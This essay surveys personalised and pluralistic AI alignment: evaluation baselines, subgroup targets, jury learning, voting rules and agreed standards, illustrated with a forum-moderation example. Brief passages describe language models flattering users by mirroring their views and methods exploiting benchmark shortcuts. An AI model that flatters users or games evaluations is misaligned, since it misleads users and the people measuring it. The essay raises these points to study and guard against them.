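A test should hold out people as well as items, since a method can do well for users in its training data and fail for new ones. The held-out items should come from different conversations or documents than the labelled examples, or nearly the same text may appear in both sets. Developers should choose settings such as λ using data from people outside the test.

A test needs several baselines to show where a score comes from. Suppose a system correctly predicts 64% of people's choices when given their own labels, 62% when given a stranger's and 57% when given none. A pooled reward model, trained on the same earlier users but given no labels from the person being predicted, scores 63%. Only 2 of the 7 points gained over no labels depend on having the right person's labels, and the system beats the pooled model by only 1 point. Comparing the system only with the no-label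 baseline would greatly overstate how much it adapts to the individual.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. A method that is right 80% of the time for half of them and 50% for the other half has the same average as one that is right 65% of the time for everyone, but it is useless to half of its users. Results for each person also show how certain the average gain is. If the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, including the noise from short tests, a study with 20 people measures the average gain with a standard error of 1.8 points. A study would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point. Having some participants label the same items twice shows how much room for improvement is left.

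A method can score well on any of these tests by using a shortcut. In the first version of Pref-LaMP, a language model wrote the rejected titles, so linear probes could identify the preferred title by detecting machine-written text. Rezk and colleagues then switched to human-written titles. The formatting bug in LoRe's code allowed a similar shortcut. To check for shortcuts, researchers can train a simple classifier on features such as length and punctuation, with no information about who made each choice. If it scores nearly as well as the personal method, the test is probably measuring something other than taste.

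The labels a person has already given are not enough to evaluate newly generated text, because they concern other answers. Researchers have to bring the same people back to judge the new outputs, which Kim and colleagues name as a major obstacle. The comparison should be blind and include some answers based on a stranger's labels, which the human tests of FSPO and of the interface method lacked.

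## Whose preferences count

A forum moderator labels 50 posts "remove" or "keep", and a filter uses those labels to decide what 5,000 members can read. One person's standard then applies to everyone else on the forum. A single reader could use the same method to hide offensive posts from themselves, and the person setting the standard would then also be the one affected by the filter's mistakes.

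### Labellers, references and the people affected

The person who supplies the labels, the person whose judgement counts as correct and the people the output affects may differ. With a personal filter, they are mostly the same person. On the forum, the moderator supplies the labels, but the judgement that counts could be that of the moderator, most members or whoever wrote the rules. The output affects readers, people whose posts are removed and the people those posts are about, some of whom may never have visited the forum.

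A filter's accuracy depends on whose judgements it is measured against. Suppose a filter matches a moderator on 90% of posts, and the moderator matches the majority of members on 70%. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the moderator's disagreements with the majority, the filter matches the majority on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, of posts. Copying the moderator perfectly would raise this only to 70%.

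The moderator's labels may not show what the moderator likes. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the responsibilities of a role can differ from a person's stable preferences. A moderator may enjoy a rude joke but remove it because the rules forbid it. A personal filter trained on those labels would hide jokes the moderator wants to see.

Pooling many people's labels still involves choosing whose judgement counts. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, report that developers usually aligned language models with feedback from fewer than 100 crowdworkers. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call this implicit personalisation, because the model adapts to a few workers and to the instructions those workers received. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, note that the population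 behind a general-purpose model is usually ill-defined, because its training draws on many undocumented groups.

### Populations, countries and subgroups

In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani use the term "human reference" for the people whose judgements define success. These people can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by attributes such as age or religion. A national average and the average for people over 50 are different targets, even if both come from the same survey data. Of the 70 related works they reviewed, only 29 clearly specified both a form of pluralism and a human reference based on real people's answers.

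If the subgroups don't overlap and together include everyone, the overall share of people who choose an answer is a weighted sum:

P(answer) = Σ w(g) P(answer | group g)

where w(g) is group g's share of the population. Many different sets of group answers give the same sum. The table shows the probability of choosing option A in the survey's example, where a model swaps the answers of two equally large groups.

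| | People | Model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The distance here is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A system that used this model to predict each person's most likely answer would be right 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The group information therefore makes the predictions worse, although the overall figures match perfectly.

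A complete reversal stays hidden only when the groups are the same size. If the first group made up 70% of the population, people would choose A 62% of the time and the model would choose it 38% of the time. Smaller errors can still cancel out when the groups differ in size. An error of 6 percentage points for the 70% cancels an opposite error of 14 points for the other 30%, so a good overall match can hide larger errors for minorities.

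A model can also miss an opinion entirely and still have a small distance. Wu and Bodhwani describe a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% has a distance of only 0.1, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

Researchers have tested whether naming a group in the prompt helps by comparing how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers with and without the name. Suppose 60% of a group would remove a post. The model outputs "remove" 50% of the time without the group's name and 90% of the time with it. The distance grows from 0.1 to 0.3, so the model responded to the name but exaggerated the group's view. A test that only checked whether the answers changed would count this as success.

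They leave individuals out of their list of human references because they treat personalisation as a separate aim. A model could reproduce the forum's overall split of opinion without being able to predict which side any member is on.

### Disagreement inside a group

Pooling a group's labels into one set recreates the problems of a population-level reward model on a smaller scale. Suppose seven of ten moderators would remove every political insult and three would keep them all. If each moderator labels one such post, seven of the ten labels are removals, and a filter that follows the majority removes every insult. The filter agrees with the moderators 70% of the time on average, but it always disagrees with three of them. Using separate labelled sets for different age groups helps only if the moderators' judgements differ by age.

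People of similar age can disagree about how offensive a comment is. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports that annotators under 30 gave a comment calling women's studies dumb the maximum offensiveness rating of 5. Most annotators aged 50 or over rated it 1, but one annotator in their early fifties rated it 5. A system that assumed this person agreed with most older annotators would predict 1 instead of 5, the largest possible error on the scale.

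Average differences between groups can be real but of little use for predicting individuals. In the same data, men's ratings averaged 1.77 and women's 1.58. If each gender's ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a randomly chosen man would rate a comment higher than a randomly chosen woman only about 55% of the time.

People in smaller groups may be more alike, but each group has fewer labels. Two genders, three age bands and three levels of education make 18 groups, so 180 labels give each group about ten. An estimate of the share of people in one group who would remove a post then has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 4 for all 180 labels. Two groups with identical views could easily appear to differ by 20 points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting the size of every group and including questions that the groups agree on,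 since a model may predict differences there that don't exist.

Developers often align models to groups because individuals give too little feedback, as Xie and colleagues explain. People may also share a preference only in a certain setting. For example, users of a therapy chatbot may all want it to act like a helpful therapist. But a group can provide information about a person without being the right target for alignment. A label bank uses other people's labels to predict one person's judgement, and the prediction is correct only if it matches that person's own.

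### Spending a small labelling budget

When the target is a set of group averages, a developer can collect more labels from the groups that the language model judges badly. Mehrotra and colleagues introduced a method for this, called Perspective-Driven Inference, in March 2026:

1. The language model rates every text.
2. A random sample of people rate some of the texts. These ratings come out of the total budget.
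3. A separate small model learns to predict the language model's squared error from the annotators' demographic attributes.
4. The system requests more human ratings where it expects larger errors, with some random sampling so that no group has a zero chance of selection. It retrains the error predictor after each batch.
5. It uses the human ratings to correct the language model's average for each group.

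Suppose a language model's average rating for a group is 2.4, and on a random sample, people's ratings average 0.5 lower than the model's. The corrected estimate is then 1.9. If some ratings were more likely to be sampled than others, each must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a rating with a 10% chance counts as ten ratings and one with a 20% chance counts as five.

They tested the method on 1,000 ratings of offensiveness and 1,000 of politeness, with a budget of 200 human ratings for each. The table shows the error in estimates of group averages, in percentage points, averaged over 20 trials.

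| Method | Offensiveness, three age groups | Offensiveness, aged 50+ | Politeness, three age groups | Politeness, aged 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with examples, uncorrected | 14.21 | 24.54 | 7.52 | 16.31 |
| Corrected with randomly sampled ratings | 3.86 | 5.64 | 6.35 | 13.63 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 6.04 | 5.24 | 7.10 | 11.23 |

Perspective-Driven Inference had the lowest error for the oldest group on both tasks, but a higher average error than random sampling. On offensiveness, the oldest group's error fell by 0.4 points while the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.38 to 7.31. Most of the improvement over the uncorrected model came from having human ratings at all. Whether the reallocation is worthwhile depends on how much more errors for the worst-served group matter than errors for everyone else.

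The reallocation was small. For politeness, people aged 50 or over supplied an average of 12.2 of the 200 ratings, compared with 9.2 under random sampling. In simulations, the method beat random sampling only when the budget covered at least a fifth of the items, and the budget in these tests covered exactly a fifth. The error predictor also can't distinguish a group whose views the language model gets wrong from one whose members disagree, so the method may collect many ratings that barely improve the estimate.

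Describing a group to the model could not replace asking its members. When GPT-5.2 was asked to rate offensiveness as someone aged 35 to 49, its confidence interval missed that group's real average in all 20 trials. Mehrotra and colleagues stress that even a correct average would describe the group and not any particular person in it. Extra sampling also means more work for members of the groups that models serve worst, so the researchers call for developers to tell them this and pay them fairly.

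### Following the individual within limits

One way to handle disagreement is to let each person set their own standard. Kirk and colleagues argued in 2023 that it may be futile to seek a single model that suits everyone, and proposed three tiers of control. National or international rules set limits that nobody can change. The company that provides the model can add its own restrictions or requirements, and users choose within those limits. For example, the law might prohibit threats on a forum, the forum's owner might ban posting home addresses, and each reader could decide whether to see swearing.

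This arrangement suits matters such as swearing, where a reader's choice has little effect on others. In 2023, OpenAI announced plans to give users more control over ChatGPT's default behaviour. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) note in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that by May 2024, ChatGPT could remember users' preferences and personal details from earlier conversations. Memory doesn't necessarily give users much control, though, because a system can draw conclusions from past conversations without asking them.

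The tiers don't settle who should set the limits, and the 2024 article leaves open both that question and what the right limits are. A company exposes other people to harm if it bans too little and imposes its own values on users if it bans too much.

### Flattery, narrowed views, privacy and harm to others

Kirk and colleagues list bias reinforcement, loss of privacy, profiling and malicious use among the risks of personalisation, but don't rank them by probability or severity. Much of their argument is based on experience with social media and recommender systems. The tests of methods that learn from a few labels mostly measured whether the system's judgements matched the person's, so they give only indirect evidence about these risks.

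Flattery can improve a system's score in such tests. If someone prefers answers that praise their ideas, an accurate personal reward model will rank those answers highly. The 2024 article notes that language models already tend to mirror the views in users' prompts. It doesn't assume that users would, on reflection, approve of personalised answers.

Labels can also train a system to resist an appealing tone, as they did in the 2025 tests of Activation Reward Models. But those labels always favoured the correct answer. Labels from someone who rewards agreement would train the system to favour an appealing tone instead. A direct test would give a system labelled sets from people with opposing politics and ask it the same factual questions with each set. The answers could reasonably differ in tone but should state the same facts.

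A filter is especially likely to narrow what a reader sees when it learns only from posts it has shown. If it wrongly predicts that a reader dislikes posts about trade unions and hides them all, the reader never labels another one, so the filter gets no labels that would correct the error. Showing a random tenth of the hidden posts would produce ten corrective labels for every hundred posts hidden, but if the prediction was right, the reader would see ten unwanted posts.

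Personal adjustments made almost no difference to accuracy in the 2026 study by Eldagla's group, so their effect on the range of views each person sees may often be small too. This is weak evidence, because many predictions could change without affecting average accuracy. Methods that exaggerate a preference, as Amulet does, could also have a larger effect. A proper test would need to record the range of views each person saw over several weeks.

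A few labels can identify someone without revealing much about them. Twenty yes-or-no labels can form about a million patterns, so an unusual pattern could single out one forum member even without a name. A system's inferences from the labels may be less precise. Many of the written profiles in the 2025 study by Ryan's group were vague enough to fit almost anyone. Such profiles reveal little, but they may describe the person wrongly, which is a separate harm if someone else relies on them.

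Withholding identities protects privacy, but it lowered accuracy in most of the 2026 tests of P3L. When the target is a population, a system may not need individual records. Wang and colleagues had a language model answer survey questions as many invented people, then weighted those people so that their combined answers matched published survey totals. The method required no demographic profiles of real individuals and no fine-tuning, and cost about 80 cents per survey.

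Harm to third parties is the hardest of these risks to address with better predictions. Suppose someone labels posts that mock a classmate as acceptable and asks a chatbot for more. A perfectly accurate personal reward model would help the chatbot write those posts. The classmate supplied no labels, so neither the labelled set nor the accuracy score reflects the harm. Preventing it requires a limit that the user can't change, or a decision that takes the classmate's interests into account.

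### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets whoever runs a classifier choose whose predicted judgements decide each case and how much weight each has. Gordon and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how individual annotators would rate a comment, and the predicted ratings of a chosen jury of annotators determine the verdict.

Suppose a comment insults a religious minority. Each juror from that minority would vote to remove it with probability 0.7, and each other juror with probability 0.2. If two of the twelve jurors belong to the minority, the expected number of votes for removal is 2 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.4. The expected number exceeds six only if at least eight jurors belong to the minority. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which in this example is giving six more seats to members of the minority.

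In the study, 18 moderators of online communities composed juries for classifying toxic comments. Their juries were more diverse, which changed the classification of 14% of the comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

Jury learning makes the choice of judges visible, but somebody still has to choose them. A moderator who wants to remove more posts can choose stricter jurors. The model also predicts the jurors' votes on a new comment from earlier labels, without asking them, so a jury can't include a group that is missing from the data.

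### Deciding collectively

Another approach is to let the people affected decide together. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Ideally, everyone affected by a system would have a say. If that is impractical, developers could ask a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Someone else would have to represent young children and animals.

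Agreeing on who votes doesn't determine the result. In one example, 23 people rank three options, which could be three policies for a forum.

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three well-known voting rules choose three different winners:

- The Borda count, which ordinary reward models implicitly apply, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20.
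- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a circle, so the rule ignores the narrowest win, A over B, and B comes first.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys several methods, including the maximal lottery, which chooses at random using probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. Here it picks A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Random choice is easier to accept for a chatbot, which can already give different answers to the same controversial question, than for a moderator who must treat similar posts alike.

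The result of a vote can also depend on how many versions of an option appear. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors count as separate options and its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26%, so the Indian restaurant wins under a rule that picks the option with the most first choices. The Borda count has a similar weakness. This problem can arise with language models because their candidate answers often include several versions of the same answer.

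The way a group combines ratings affects whether its members have a reason to lie. Suppose one person would rate an answer 3 out of 10 and two others would rate it 6. The average is 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4 by giving the answer a 0. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help. However, the median also ignores how strongly the person in the minority objects.

### What a vote needs to know

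One choice per person is not enough to distinguish indifference from disagreement. If half of all choices favour A, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. Asking each person to choose again can separate these cases. Indifferent people would choose the same option twice 50% of the time, while people who choose their favourite with probability 0.9 would do so 82% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full mix of preferences, while one is not.

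Maximising the product of people's benefits, rather than their average, takes account of how the benefits are shared. Suppose one answer gives everybody a benefit of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 in both cases. For one person from each half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 under the first answer and 3 × 1 = 3 under the second, so a rule that maximises the product ranks the equal answer higher.

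A reward model can contradict a preference that everyone shares. Suppose the reward must be a linear function of length, and everyone ranks a 300-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a rambling 120-word answer third. The best fit gives longer answers higher rewards, because this gets two of the three pairwise comparisons right, but it wrongly ranks the 120-word answer above the 100-word one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that common ways of fitting a linear reward to fixed embeddings can all fail like this. The same problem can affect a linear probe trained on one person's choices.

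A collective decision can be made without changing the language model's weights. In one proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, the language model writes many answers to a prompt, a separate preference model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each answer, and a voting rule selects one. Developers would have to train the preference model beforehand.

The result depends on which mistakes the preference model makes, so a model that is more accurate about individuals can produce a worse collective decision. Suppose 60% of members would keep a post and 40% would remove it. If the model is right about 65% of each group, it predicts that 53% would keep the post, and a large simulated vote reaches the right verdict. Now suppose it is right about everyone who would remove the post but only 65% of those who would keep it. It is then right about 79% of members, but it predicts that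 only 39% would keep the post, so the vote reaches the wrong verdict.

People who can't agree could also use separate systems. For example, a forum could offer one room with strict moderation and one without. This works less well when the outputs affect outsiders, since the strict room's rules don't protect an outsider whom members mock in the other room. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for everybody, and that AI systems with different goals could come into conflict.

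### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against using preferences as the target of alignment, because they don't adequately represent human values and theories of rational choice don't establish which preferences are acceptable. It argues that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

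On the forum, the filter would then have to predict whether a post breaks the agreed rules, rather than whether the moderator would like to remove it. The moderator's 50 labels would still be useful as examples of how to apply the rules, but some could be wrong. If two moderators label the same post differently, a system based on preferences can treat both labels as correct. Under agreed rules, either one moderator has misapplied them or the rules are unclear and members need to revise them.

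Negotiating a standard doesn't avoid the problems of voting, because members may disagree about the rules as much as about the posts. They would still have to decide who takes part and what happens when talks fail. A strong majority could also agree on a rule that treats a minority badly, unless the negotiation gives the minority some protection.

Many choices, such as whether a recipe should be chatty or brief, are also just matters of the user's taste. The standard for an assistant's role could leave those choices to the user. An assistant could then learn a user's preferred tone from ten labels without letting those labels decide whether it helps the user mock a classmate.
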